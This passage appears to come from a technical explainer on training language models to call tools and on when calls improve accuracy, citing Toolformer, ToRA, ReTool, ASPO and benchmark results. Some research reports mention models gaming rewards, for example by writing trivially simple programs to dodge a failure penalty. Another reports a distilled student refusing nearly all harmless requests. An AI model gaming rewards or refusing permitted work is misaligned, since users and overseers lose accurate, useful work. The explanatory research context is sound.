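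Suppose the second search returns the population from 2014, which was 100,000. The calculator divides 540 million by 100,000 and returns 5,400. This is 20 percent too high, but a reader has no reason to doubt it. A large unit error, such as confusing kilowatt-hours with megawatt-hours, is easier to notice because it makes the result wrong by a factor of 1,000. But confusing US tons with metric tons changes a figure by only about 10 percent, and the population of a town alone can differ by almost any amount from a count that includes its suburbs.

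One safeguard is to store the year with each figure and have the program compare them before dividing:

```python
electricity = {"kwh": 540_000_000, "year": 2024}
population = {"people": 100_000, "year": 2014}
assert electricity["year"] == population["year"], "years differ"
print(electricity["kwh"] / population["people"])
```

Python stops at the third line and reports that the years differ, which signals that the model has to search again. The check depends on the model copying the years correctly from its sources. If a snippet gives no date and the model fills in 2024, the program will print 5,400.

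Żywot and colleagues report a case with two such errors. The question asked how many thousand hours Eliud Kipchoge would need to run from the Earth to the Moon at his record marathon pace, using the Moon's minimum distance from Wikipedia. In one run, Qwen3-32B used 363,104 kilometres, close to the Moon's average distance at its nearest point in each orbit. In another, it used the minimum, about 356,353 kilometres. At the speeds the model used, the two distances give about 17,357 and 17,053 hours, which both round to 17 thousand. The first run was marked wrong only because the model answered 17000 instead of 17, so it would have received full credit with the wrong distance if it had used the right unit.

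## How models are trained to make calls

People usually do calculations and look up facts before they write, so their text contains the results but not the steps. For example, a web page may say that 29 percent of participants passed a test without showing that the writer entered 400 ÷ 1,400 into a calculator. Ordinary training text therefore contains very few tool calls. Developers can make up for this by putting examples in the prompt or by training the model. To train it, they add calls to ordinary text, have the model imitate recorded solutions, or let it attempt problems and reward correct answers.

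### Adding calls to ordinary text

In an early example of such training, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, marked the calculations in worked solutions to the GSM8K word problems, as in `4*2 = <<4*2=8>>8 dozen cookies`. GPT-3 models trained on these solutions wrote such marks themselves, and a calculator then supplied the result in place of the model's own digits. Parisi, Zhao and Fiedel (2022), in *TALM*, had the model help produce its own training data. According to *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), the model repeatedly completed tasks with a tool, and the completed tasks went back into the training set. Both methods trained models for particular kinds of task.

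In February 2023, three months after *PAL*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues published *Toolformer*, which describes a way to add calls to any text without human labels. They started with GPT-J, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, and gave it a calculator, a question-answering system, a Wikipedia search engine, a translation system and a calendar.

For each tool, the researchers wrote a prompt with a few examples of sensible calls. Given this prompt and a web text, the model assigns a probability to starting a call at each position in the text. The method keeps the positions where that probability is above a threshold, up to a maximum number, and the model writes several possible calls at each one. Software then runs all the calls. Most of them are useless, so the last step filters those out.

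The filter tests whether a call and its return make the next few words on the page easier to predict. Let x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on be the tokens that follow the position of the call, and let z be any extra text placed in front of the page. The loss is

L(z) = −Σ wₜ × log P(xₜ | z, the page so far)

A low loss means that the model gave the actual words a high probability. The weights wₜ are 5/15, 4/15, 3/15, 2/15 and 1/15 for the first five tokens and zero after that, so a call has to help almost immediately. The method keeps a call if

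min(L(nothing), L(call without return)) − L(call with return) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that the researchers set separately for each tool.

One of the paper's examples is a page about Venus, whose mean temperature is 735 kelvin, where the writer would have expected 499. The page describes Venus as "1.47 (735 / 499) times hotter than it should be". The model generated a call dividing 735 by 499 just before the figure, and the calculator returned 1.47. This call scored 1.59, meaning it multiplied the probability of the next five tokens by about 4.9 on a weighted average. The example also shows why the formula includes the call without its result. The expression 735 / 499 appears on the page right after 1.47, so a call containing those numbers could make them easier to predict even without the result, and the comparison removes that advantage.

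In another example, from a medical text, 85 patients (23 percent) reached a hospital ward alive, and 65 percent of them had a heart condition. Before the 65, the model generated a call to divide 85 by 23. The result, 3.70, is meaningless here and didn't help predict the next words, so the call scored −0.02. At a threshold of 1.0, the method keeps the Venus call and drops this one.

Processing more than a million documents produced only a few thousand examples of useful calculator calls, even though the researchers searched only texts with at least three numbers. A threshold of 0.5 left 3,680 examples, 1.0 left 994, and 2.0 left 138.

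The filter favours calls whose results make the text easier to predict, even if those results are false. When a page gave the length of the Nile as 6,853 kilometres, a call that returned the same figure scored 2.08. If the page had given a wrong length, a call returning that length would have scored well, and one returning the correct length would probably have scored badly. Irrelevant results can also score well by chance. For a page containing the phrase "catch this fast train to success", a Wikipedia search returned an unrelated passage about a 1971 song called *Fast Train*, which scored 0.92. Schick and colleagues argue that some of this noise is useful because it keeps the model from always following results blindly.

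The researchers inserted the surviving calls and returns into the texts and trained GPT-J on them using ordinary next-token prediction. The trained model, Toolformer, solved 40.4 percent of the school word problems in ASDiv, and 14.8 percent with its calls disabled. GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger, solved 14.0 percent. The original GPT-J solved 7.5 percent, so training on calls and their results seems to have also improved the model's own arithmetic.

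These scores depend on a change that made calls easier to trigger. Normally, a model starts a call only when the token that opens one is the most likely next token. Schick and colleagues let Toolformer start a call whenever that token was among the ten most likely. On T-REx, a set of sentences each missing a fact, this raised the share of sentences with a call from 40.3 to 98.1 percent and accuracy from 47.8 to 53.5 percent.

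But under the looser rule, the model also lost its calibration, meaning the match between its calls and its need for them. Under the stricter rule, Toolformer correctly completed 44.3 percent of the sentences where it made no call, compared with 34.9 percent of the whole set when calls were disabled, so it had been skipping calls on the easier sentences. Under the looser rule, it correctly completed 22.5 percent of the few sentences where it still made no call.

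Toolformer also can't look up two figures and divide them. The method generates the calls for each tool independently, so the training data contains no examples of one call using another's result. The tests also allowed only one call per question, to stop the model from calling tools in an endless loop.

### Imitating recorded solutions

A model can learn to chain tool calls by training on solutions that contain several of them. In *ToRA*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 solve the training problems from GSM8K and MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, by alternating written reasoning with Python programs. They kept only the solutions that reached the right answer without a tool error, about 16,000 in total. These covered 98.2 percent of the GSM8K problems and 83.1 percent of the MATH problems, which are harder.

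They then trained Llama 2 and Code Llama models to reproduce the solutions. Suppose a solution to question q consists of reasoning r₁, program a₁, output o₁, reasoning r₂, program a₂ and so on. The training minimises

−Σ log P(rᵢ₊₁ aᵢ₊₁ | q, r₁ a₁ o₁ … rᵢ aᵢ oᵢ)

The outputs appear only to the right of the bar, so the model learns to continue from an output but not to write one.

GPT-4 usually supplied one solution per problem, and a model that has learned only one approach may fail if it starts differently. To add variety, Gou and colleagues had the newly trained models attempt each problem 64 times. They kept the correct solutions, and they cut the wrong ones off partway and had a larger model finish them, since a wrong solution often starts correctly. The final training set had 69,000 solutions. After training on it, the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 44.6 percent of MATH.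 It solved 40.2 percent without the added solutions and 36.8 percent when the solutions contained programs but no written reasoning. The original Code Llama of the same size solved 16.6 percent when it wrote programs from examples in a prompt.

Solutions kept for their right answers can still contain flawed reasoning, as Cobbe and colleagues had already noticed. A much weaker model trained to imitate GPT-4 also learns to call tools where GPT-4 did, although it needs help in other places.

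### Rewarding right answers

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem with live access to the tool, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so nobody has to record a solution or decide where a call belongs. However, developers need problems with answers that software can check.

Many of these systems use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same problem several times. The advantage of an attempt measures how much better it did than the others:

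A = (r − mean of all rewards) ÷ standard deviation of all rewards

where r is the attempt's own reward. As an invented example, a model makes four attempts at 987 × 654. In the first, it uses a calculator and correctly answers 645,498. It multiplies in text in the second and third and gets both wrong, and in the fourth it gives the calculator the wrong number. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The first attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = 1.73, and each of the others has −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58.

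Training then makes every token the model wrote in the first attempt more likely, including those of the call, and every token it wrote in the other three less likely. The fourth attempt makes calling the calculator slightly less likely, but over thousands of problems calls become more common where they tend to lead to right answers. If all four attempts are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

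The reward is the same whether a call produced the right answer or merely came before it. If the model runs a pointless program and then solves the problem in text, the program gets full credit too. The reward also doesn't require the model to use a tool's output, and models trained this way sometimes discard correct results.

An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the reward and compares each attempt's reward with that prediction, rather than with the rewards of other attempts. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried both methods on models that learned to use a search engine. The models learned faster with GRPO, but their training could collapse after many steps, whereas it stayed stable with PPO.

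### Masking what the tool wrote

The record of an attempt also contains text that the model didn't write, such as program output or Wikipedia passages. If the training treated this text like the rest, it would teach the model to produce search results and program outputs itself. Developers therefore mask the returned tokens. The model still reads them, but they don't count in the training objective, which for one attempt is

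J = (1 ÷ Σmₜ) × Σ mₜ × min(ρₜ × A, clip(ρₜ) × A)

Here mₜ is 1 for a token the model wrote and 0 for a token from the tool. The ratio ρₜ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio within a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, which limits how much a single lucky attempt can change the model.

Li, Zou and Liu (2025) report in *ToRL* that masking made training much more stable, because the model wasn't trained to memorise specific outputs. Jin and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model answered an average of 43.1 percent of questions correctly across seven benchmarks when they masked the search results during training, and 34.3 percent when they didn't. Masking excludes only text the model didn't write. In *R-Search* (2025), for example, the model writes down evidence it has taken from the search results, and the training counts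 those tokens although the information came from the search.

Masking doesn't solve every problem with returned text. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleTIR*, found that program output often looks very different from the text a model learned from. After reading it, the model writes more erratically and produces tokens to which it gave a very low probability. The next turn builds on that text, so the writing gets worse. In one example, the model was writing nonsense by the fourth turn. The mask doesn't cover this nonsense, because the model wrote it.

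Unlikely tokens can also wreck the training. The size of each update depends partly on how probable the token was. If the model is choosing between two tokens, this factor is about 0.014 for a token it gave a probability of 99 percent and 1.40 for one it gave 1 percent, so the unlikely token has about 100 times the effect. The clip function doesn't always help, because it sets no upper limit on the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one when the advantage is negative. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 between updates, the ratio is 100, and clipping doesn't reduce it if the attempt failed and so has a negative advantage.

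Every token in a failed attempt receives the same negative advantage, so sensible early turns get the same penalty as the nonsense that follows them. The model can then learn to avoid multi-turn solutions altogether.

Xue and colleagues solve both problems by leaving an attempt out of the update if any of its turns is void, meaning that the turn contains neither a complete program nor a final answer. This can happen, for example, when the model repeats itself or stops in the middle of its code. Training remained stable with this filter, but training without it produced worse results than training the model to reason in text alone. Filtering directly for unlikely tokens or extreme ratios didn't work.

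### Results of reinforcement learning

In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest comparison of reinforcement learning with imitation. They replaced the hand calculations in existing text solutions with programs, then trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to imitate the rewritten solutions, which raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 26.7 to 40.9 percent. Reinforcement learning with PPO and a Python interpreter then raised it to 67.0 percent in 400 training steps. A version trained to reason only in text reached 40.0 percent after 1,080 steps.

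Three other systems from 2025 were trained without the imitation stage. The table compares each one with a similar model trained by reinforcement learning without the tool. The figures are percentages of correct answers on AIME 2024, except for Search-R1, where they are averages over seven sets of factual questions.

| System | Published | Tool | Parameters | Trained without the tool | Trained with the tool |
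|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | March 2025 | Wikipedia search | 7 billion | 27.6 | 43.1 |
| ToRL | March 2025 | Python | 7 billion | about 29 | 43.3 |
| ReTool | April 2025 | Python | 32 billion | 40.0 | 67.0 |
| SimpleTIR | September 2025 | Python | 7 billion | 22.1 | 50.5 |

The gains are between 14 and 28 percentage points. ToRL's score of 43.3 percent represents 13 correct answers from a single attempt at each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. The ReTool and SimpleTIR scores are more reliable because they average 32 attempts per problem. All four systems start from Qwen2.5 models, so it is unclear how well the method works with other model families. The ToRL paper reports an average of 62.1 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model across five mathematics benchmarks, but the five scores it lists average 56.1 percent.

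The improvement comes from the training as well as the tool. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model solved 51.9 percent of MATH500, a selection of MATH problems, in text and 18.0 percent with Python. After the SimpleTIR training, it solved 88.4 percent with Python. Lin and Xu's proofs do not cover how a model learns to find good solutions.

Search-R1 also did better than a system that always searched once and put the results in the prompt. That system, which used the same search engine and a model of the same size, averaged 30.4 percent. The difference was small on PopQA, whose questions are about Wikidata facts: Search-R1 scored 45.7 percent and the single-search system 39.2 percent. It was much larger on Bamboogle, where Search-R1 scored 43.2 percent and the single-search system 20.8 percent. Bamboogle's questions require several facts, so a model that can search again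 after reading the first results has an obvious advantage.

Although the models weren't rewarded for using tools, they called them more and more as training went on. The share of ToRL's solutions that contained code rose from 40 to 80 percent in the first 100 steps, and ReTool's share reached nearly 98 percent. Search-R1 also made more searches. ReTool's programs became almost five times as long, while its full responses shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000 because code replaced long calculations. The models also learned to repair their code after an error message, although they weren't rewarded for that either.

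Researchers disagree about whether a model should imitate solutions first. Feng and colleagues use imitation to give ReTool basic competence. Xue and colleagues, who developed SimpleTIR, argue that imitation limits the strategies a model can discover. They describe solutions in which SimpleTIR checks one result against another without having learned this from examples. At 32 billion parameters, SimpleTIR scored 59.9 percent on AIME 2024, below ReTool's 67.0, and the two were nearly equal on AIME 2025 (49.2 and 49.3). These scores don't show which approach is better, because the starting models and training data also differed.

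Later work tries to do without prepared problems as well. In *Tool-R0* (2026), one copy of a model generates tasks that require tools, and another tries to solve them. Each copy has its own reward, and the tasks adapt as the solver improves. The system then has to judge answers to questions that no person has checked.

### Rewards that charge for calls

A reward based only on the outcome doesn't penalize calls, although each one takes time and sometimes money. Toolformer's filter also ignores this time and expense, which Schick and colleagues list as a limitation. Calls slow training too. Li and colleagues measured 118 seconds per training step without tools, 237 seconds when the model could make one call per solution, and 288 seconds when it could make two. They normally allowed only one call, although a second raised average accuracy by about two points.

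This kind of limit stops the model from making many calls but doesn't teach it which ones to skip. *Guided by Trajectories* (2026) describes AutoTIR, a system that uses a mixed reward to train a model to decide whether to call a tool and, if so, whether to run code or search. The simplest version of such a reward subtracts a small amount for each call, so a right answer with one call scores higher than a right answer with four.

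Deducting reward for each call can penalize correct answers in methods that compare attempts within a group, as Lin and Xu explain. Suppose all four attempts at a problem are right, and they use one, two, three and four calls. With a deduction of 0.01 per call, the rewards are 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96. The mean is 0.975 and the standard deviation 0.0112, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The last attempt is right, but its advantage is more negative than those of the wrong answers in the multiplication example. Lowering the deduction to 0.0001 per call leaves the advantages the same, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the deduction.

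Lin and Xu wanted their model to call Python earlier, because it tended to reason at length in text and call Python only at the end. When they added a bonus for early calls to the reward, training collapsed.

Their solution, Advantage Shaping Policy Optimization (ASPO), leaves the reward alone and adjusts the advantage afterwards. For each right answer that uses code, the new advantage is

A = A₀ + clip(δ × (p − p̄) ÷ L̄, −k × A₀, k × A₀)

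A₀ is the ordinary advantage, based only on correctness, and p is the position of the first call in the response. p̄ and L̄ are the mean position of the first call and the mean length of these responses. A negative δ favours early calls. The clip function limits the adjustment to a fraction k of A₀, so if k is below 1, a correct answer with a positive ordinary advantage still has a positive advantage after the adjustment.

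Suppose three of four attempts are correct, which gives each of the three an ordinary advantage of 0.58. Their first calls come after 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, and their mean length is 8,000 tokens. With δ = −2 and k = 0.7, the adjustments would be 0.5, 0 and −0.5, but the limit reduces them to 0.40, 0 and −0.40. The advantages become 0.98, 0.58 and 0.17, all still positive. If all four attempts are correct, the ordinary advantage and the adjustment are both zero, which avoids the problem that made the simpler method fail.

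ASPO moved the average first call from about 4,000 tokens into the response to about 1,000. On one hard AIME 2025 problem, the ordinary model made no call in 4 of 16 attempts and a median of two calls overall. The ASPO model called Python in all 16 attempts, with a median of 13 calls, and made more than 20 calls in a quarter of them. Lin and Xu looked through many solutions and found no meaningless code inserted just to earn the adjustment, but the extra calls didn't improve accuracy. The same formula could in principle discourage calls if it used the number of calls instead of the position of the first one, but the experiment only tested encouraging them.

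Li and colleagues subtracted 0.5 from the model's reward when its program failed to run, but this didn't improve accuracy. They suspect the model avoided the penalty by writing very simple programs, which are less likely to fail but also less likely to solve a hard problem.

### Learning a teacher's habits

A model can also learn from another model when to call a tool. In on-policy distillation, a smaller student model writes its own answers and the training moves its probabilities closer to those of a larger teacher. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (Strauss, Fowl and Razin, November 2026) reports an experiment in which the student can either do the calculation itself or call a calculator.

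The researchers generated 6,000 arithmetic problems. They prompted the model to prefer solving each problem directly and to use the calculator only if direct calculation risked an error. The teacher, Qwen3-8B, called the calculator in just 7.2 percent of its answers. The researchers trained the student, Qwen3-1.7B, in two ways. Token-level training compares the two models' probabilities for the next token at each point in an answer, while sequence-level training compares their probabilities for whole answers.

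With sequence-level training, the student called the calculator on nearly every problem, answered almost all of them correctly and did better than its teacher. Token-level training moved the student towards the teacher's tendency to calculate directly, and its accuracy stayed much lower.

Sequence-level training didn't teach the student that calculators are reliable. It favours any opening after which the two models agree about the rest. Once a call has begun, both models are nearly certain how to finish it, because they only have to copy the expression from the problem. A direct calculation leaves many more places to disagree. The paper proves that the student learns as if from an altered teacher, which gives each possible next token v a probability proportional to

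P(v) × e^(−D(v))

where P(v) is the real teacher's probability and D(v) measures how much the two models disagree about everything after v. Suppose the teacher starts a call with a probability of 7.2 percent, and that D is 0.1 after the start of a call and 5 after the start of a direct calculation. These two values of D are invented. The altered teacher would then start a call with a probability of about 91 percent.

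The same bias can do harm when the short, predictable answer is wrong for the request. In another experiment in the paper, the teacher refused 17.5 percent of harmless requests, and a student trained at the sequence level refused nearly all of them, because refusals are also short and formulaic. The benefit for arithmetic may be temporary. The objective is lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly, so in theory longer training should bring the student's calculator use back down.

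Large developers now use on-policy distillation to combine several specialised models into one. Strauss and colleagues cite 2026 technical reports on DeepSeek-V4, MiMo-V2-Flash and Nemotron-Cascade 2, among others, and note that token-level training is the more common form. A student trained at the token level tends to call tools about as often as its teacher, even if it can't do some of the sums that the teacher can do without a tool.

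## When a call improves the answer

Even a perfect calculator can lower a model's accuracy if the model makes more mistakes using it than it would make calculating alone.

### The break-even condition

Let f be the chance that the model's formulation is right, u the chance that it uses a correct return properly, and a the accuracy of its unaided answer, the one it gives without a tool. If the tool always runs correctly and lucky answers are rare, calling raises accuracy on average when

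f × u > a

This is the earlier formula for P(correct) with P(E | F) set to 1 and ε to 0. For a model that writes the right formulation 93 percent of the time and uses the tool's result properly 98 percent of the time, f × u is about 0.91. Calling the tool every time would lower accuracy by about 4 percentage points if the model's unaided accuracy is 95 percent, but raise it by about 86 points if its unaided accuracy is 5 percent, as it might be on long multiplications.

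Averages can mislead, because questions that are hard to formulate are often hard to answer unaided as well. A model that misreads the bakery problem and subtracts the returned loaves gets 62 with or without a calculator. In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions both ways:

| | Right with a call | Wrong with a call |
|---|---|---|
| Right unaided | 84 | 1 |
| Wrong unaided | 7 | 8 |

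Calling the tool every time raises the model's score from 85 to 91 correct answers out of 100. But the calls correct only 7 of the 15 answers the model gets wrong unaided. Someone who knew only the averages might expect them to correct 91 percent of those answers, or nearly 14. Even a perfect rule for when to call would reach only 92 percent, one point more than calling every time.

### Need, utility and cost

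Wu and colleagues measured the effect of individual tool calls across seven models, two tools and six tasks. Each model answered every question without the tool, then with a forced call, and then choosing for itself whether to call the tool.

A model needs a tool for a question if its unaided score falls below an acceptable level. The utility of a call is the score with a forced call minus the score without one. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a model with an unaided score of 0.8 can gain at most 0.2. Utility is negative if the call lowers the score. Need depends only on the model and the question, whereas utility also depends on what the tool returns and how the model uses it.

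A call also has to be worth its cost. If a right answer is worth V and a call costs c, calling pays when

(f × u − a) × V > c

When a right answer is worth 10 cents, a call that raises accuracy from 99 to 100 percent is worth making if it costs less than a tenth of a cent. If the budget covers only a fixed number of calls, they should go to the questions where a call has the largest positive utility.

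### Web search in seven models

In the main search task, the models wrote a paragraph about each of 500 names and terms from real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4o split each paragraph into separate claims and checked them on the web, and the score is the share of claims it judged correct. The table gives average scores and, in brackets, the percentage of questions for which the model searched.

| Model | No search | Forced search | Model decides | Best choice in hindsight |
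|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30) | 0.81 (61) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56) | 0.88 (51) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95) | 0.87 (60) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100) | 0.83 (57) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0) | 0.88 (51) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92) | 0.85 (59) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32) | 0.94 (39) |

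Requiring models to search raised the score of every open model by at least 0.11, but raised that of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, by only 0.01. When search was optional, Mistral never searched and so missed a gain of 0.13. GPT-5.5 searched for about a third of the entities and scored no better than without search.

The last column is the average score when only the better of the two answers to each question is counted. No real system can choose this way, because it would have to see both scores first. The column also overstates what better decisions could achieve, because scores vary by chance and picking the higher of two raises the average even if search has no effect. GPT-5.5 chose its tokens with some randomness, so part of its rise from 0.86 to 0.94 is probably due to chance.

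Search mostly helped where the unaided answer was poor. Without search, GPT-OSS-120B scored below about 0.9 on 350 entities, and search clearly improved 44 percent of those answers. On the other 150, search made 32 percent of the answers clearly worse, including the one for "Sky Blue". Without search, the model described the colour and scored 1. The search results were mostly about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, so the model wrote about the club and scored 0.58. Among other mistakes, it reversed the old and new names of the club's stadium.

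The other two search tasks gave mixed results. On 500 questions from real users, forced search lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0.53 to 0.45 and raised GPT-5.5's from 0.85 to 0.87. The third task used 314 short factual questions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of tool use. Forced search raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy from 20 to 62 percent but lowered GPT-5.5's from 65 to 57 percent. It corrected about 11 percent of GPT-5.5's answers and changed about 19 percent from right to wrong.

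GPT-5.5's BFCL results also show the problem with averages. If its failures with and without search were independent, it would have answered 85 percent of the questions correctly in at least one of the two conditions. The actual figure was 76 percent, so it tended to fail on the same questions with and without search.

### The calculator and word problems

When a model uses a calculator, any mistakes come from the model. Wu and colleagues tested this with products of two to seven numbers of up to four digits, squares of numbers with 4 to 40 digits, and GSM-Hard, the word problems with large numbers. The table gives the percentage of right answers without the calculator and when the model was forced to call it.

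| Model | Products | Squares | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90 → 100 | 11 → 100 | 66 → 64 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 42 → 100 | 1 → 100 | 62 → 57 |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 78 → 100 | 0 → 95 | 60 → 56 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 42 → 100 | 1 → 100 | 59 → 55 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99 → 100 | 81 → 100 | 72 → 75 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 31 → 29 | 0 → 66 | 52 → 28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 18 → 2 |

In the first five models, calling the calculator for a pure multiplication nearly always fixed a wrong answer and almost never spoiled a right one. The question already contains the expression, so the model only has to copy it into the call and copy the result into its answer. Llama 3.2 3B couldn't do even this reliably. Calling the calculator spoiled 166 of its right answers on the multiplications and corrected none of its wrong ones.

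Forced calls lowered the scores of six of the seven models on GSM-Hard. Llama 3.2 3B solved 10 problems that it had missed without calls, but missed 219 that it had solved without them. These problems require the model to turn a story into an expression. The experiment may have made that harder than usual, because the model wrote its call before its answer and so may have had to choose an expression before working through the problem. In the 2022 experiments on program writing, accuracy also dropped sharply when the model had to put the whole calculation into one expression.

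The faulty reference answers in GSM-Hard probably don't explain the losses, because they lower the scores in both conditions and some of them favour the calculator.

### Predicting need and utility

Asking a model whether it needs help is an unreliable way to decide when it should call a tool. Wu and colleagues tried three wordings of the question, including "Do you know the answer to the question?", and the models' replies changed noticeably with the wording. The replies also did not consistently predict whether a model would call a tool. GPT-5.5 rarely reported needing help on GSM-Hard, yet it sometimes used the calculator on problems where it had reported no need.

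For each open model, the researchers trained a small neural network to predict need from the final layer's activations at the end of the question. For most models, this network was more accurate than the model's own statements. With GPT-OSS-120B on the entity task, it ranked a question with need above one without it 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Letting the estimator decide when to call raised Mistral's score on the entity task from 0.70 to 0.79. On GSM-Hard, it cut Gemma's calls from 94 to 29 percent of the problems and raised accuracy from 56 to 59 percent. It also helped when calls were limited to 40 percent of the products, raising Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy from 66 to 82 percent. However, the baseline in that comparison was weak, because it allowed every call the model made until it reached the limit.

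But a model may be unable to use the tool even when it can't solve the problem alone. On GSM-Hard, the estimator increased the share of problems on which Mistral called the tool from 5 to 43 percent, and Mistral's accuracy fell from 51 to 43 percent. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy rose from 2 to 10 percent, but it would have scored 18 percent with no calls.

The researchers also trained estimators to predict utility directly, but these brought only small and inconsistent gains, even when they also received a description of the tool. One likely reason is that a model's activations before a search can't contain the results the search engine will return.

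The experiments limited each response to 512 tokens, which Wu and colleagues note may understate the value of tools for models that can reason at length about what they find. The limit could also exaggerate the calculator's value, since a model without one has little room to write out a long multiplication. The factual scores depend on GPT-4o's verdicts, which three people checked on only 100 responses. They agreed with 92 to nearly 100 percent of the verdicts, but the researchers call this check limited because there were so few disagreements to compare.

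### Matching the tool to the task

Which tool a model calls can matter as much as whether it calls one. In *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) generated new problems for 44 kinds of task and tested models with no tool, a calculator, a Python interpreter, web search, or all three. The table shows some of GPT-5's results, in percent.

| Task | No tool | Calculator | Code | Web search |
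|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division | 78.6 | 96.8 | 95.2 | 78.8 |
| Multiplication | 82.4 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 82.6 |
| Sorting | 87.2 | 87.4 | 96.4 | 87.4 |
| Geometric sequences | 54.2 | 78.4 | 76.8 | 54.4 |
| Fibonacci sequences | 58.4 | 72.6 | 84.2 | 58.6 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 34.2 | 35.1 | 78.4 | 34.4 |
| Logic grid puzzles | 31.2 | 31.8 | 58.4 | 31.4 |
| Sudoku (9 × 9) | 12.3 | 12.8 | 67.2 | 12.4 |

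The calculator was slightly better than code for most plain arithmetic, perhaps because an expression leaves less room for mistakes than a program. Code was far better for tasks that involve searching through possibilities or tracking many steps. Tower of Hanoi, for example, requires moving a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Seven disks take 127 moves, which a short program can list without losing track of the disks.

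The paper reports a gain from code of 15 to 55 percent across all tasks, but its figures show smaller gains on many easy ones. Finding the largest number in a list, for instance, improved by only 4 points. Web search added almost nothing because the problems were new and their answers weren't online. On published mathematics benchmarks, however, search raised GPT-5's scores by 16 to 17 points, which Srivastava and colleagues take as a sign that the model was finding the answers on the web.

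The results with all three tools are harder to interpret. On the easy tasks, GPT-5-nano scored 58.3 percent without tools, 71.8 percent with code and 96.1 percent with all three. But the paper also reports that the same model's score on the easy tasks rose from 52 to 96 percent when it reasoned for longer, so the high score with all three tools may come mostly from extra reasoning.

The paper also reports how well models handle the tools, which makes it possible to estimate when a call helps. GPT-5 wrote correct code 91.3 percent of the time and interpreted results correctly 88.7 percent of the time. If these rates are independent, a call would give a correct answer about 81 percent of the time. For Qwen2.5-3B the rates were 37.4 and 32.1 percent, so a call would give a correct answer about 12 percent of the time. Without tools, that model's accuracy was 45.5 percent on the easy tasks and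 8.1 percent on the hard ones, so on average calls would help it only on the hard ones. The estimate is crude, because models probably write better code for easy tasks than for hard ones.

### Excessive calls

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools hurt accuracy on questions a model can already answer. Each model first attempted every GSM8K word problem eight times without tools. A problem counted as simple for a model if the model answered it correctly at least four times, and as complex otherwise. The models then had access to tools and could choose whether to use them. The table gives accuracy in percent, without and with tools.

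| Model | Simple problems | Complex problems | Calls per problem, simple / complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3 → 95.0 | 11.2 → 17.0 | 0.10 / 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 | 98.0 → 86.5 | 11.9 → 62.9 | 0.86 / 0.88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.0 → 72.8 | 23.4 → 68.5 | 0.44 / 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.3 → 94.2 | 9.0 → 20.1 | 0.98 / 1.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6 → 39.4 | 23.2 → 8.9 | 0.70 / 0.58 |

With tools, most models became less accurate on the simple problems and more accurate on the complex ones, as the break-even condition predicts. Yet they called tools about equally often on both. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved more than 90 percent of the time without tools, but often made none on problems where its accuracy without tools was below 20 percent.

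Zeng and colleagues blame the losses on the extra text that calls add, which may distract the model. This can't fully explain GPT-5.2's losses. It made only about one call per ten simple problems, so each call would have had to spoil the answer more than 40 percent of the time. The prompt that introduces the tools probably changed some answers by itself. Some of the gain on complex problems also comes from how the problems were sorted, because a model that was unlucky in its first eight attempts will tend to do better in the next eight, with or without tools.

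Training with an outcome reward can encourage excessive calls because the reward doesn't penalize them. Zeng and colleagues found that models trained this way made 65 percent more calls on simple problems than ordinary open models. When they also rewarded efficiency, calls fell by 66.7 percent in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 60.7 percent in a 32-billion-parameter one, with no loss of accuracy. Another method trained a 32-billion-parameter model to prefer correct solutions with few calls over those with many. This cut calls by 82.8 percent and raised accuracy by 3 percent.

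### Missed calls

On other benchmarks, models skip necessary calls more often than they make needless ones. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 750 tasks that required a tool and 250 that didn't, in fields such as finance, medicine and law. The models skipped 12 to 29 percent of the required calls. Seventeen of them made needless calls on fewer than 2 percent of the tasks that didn't need a tool. The other two, both Llama 3.1 models, did so on 78 and 98 percent.

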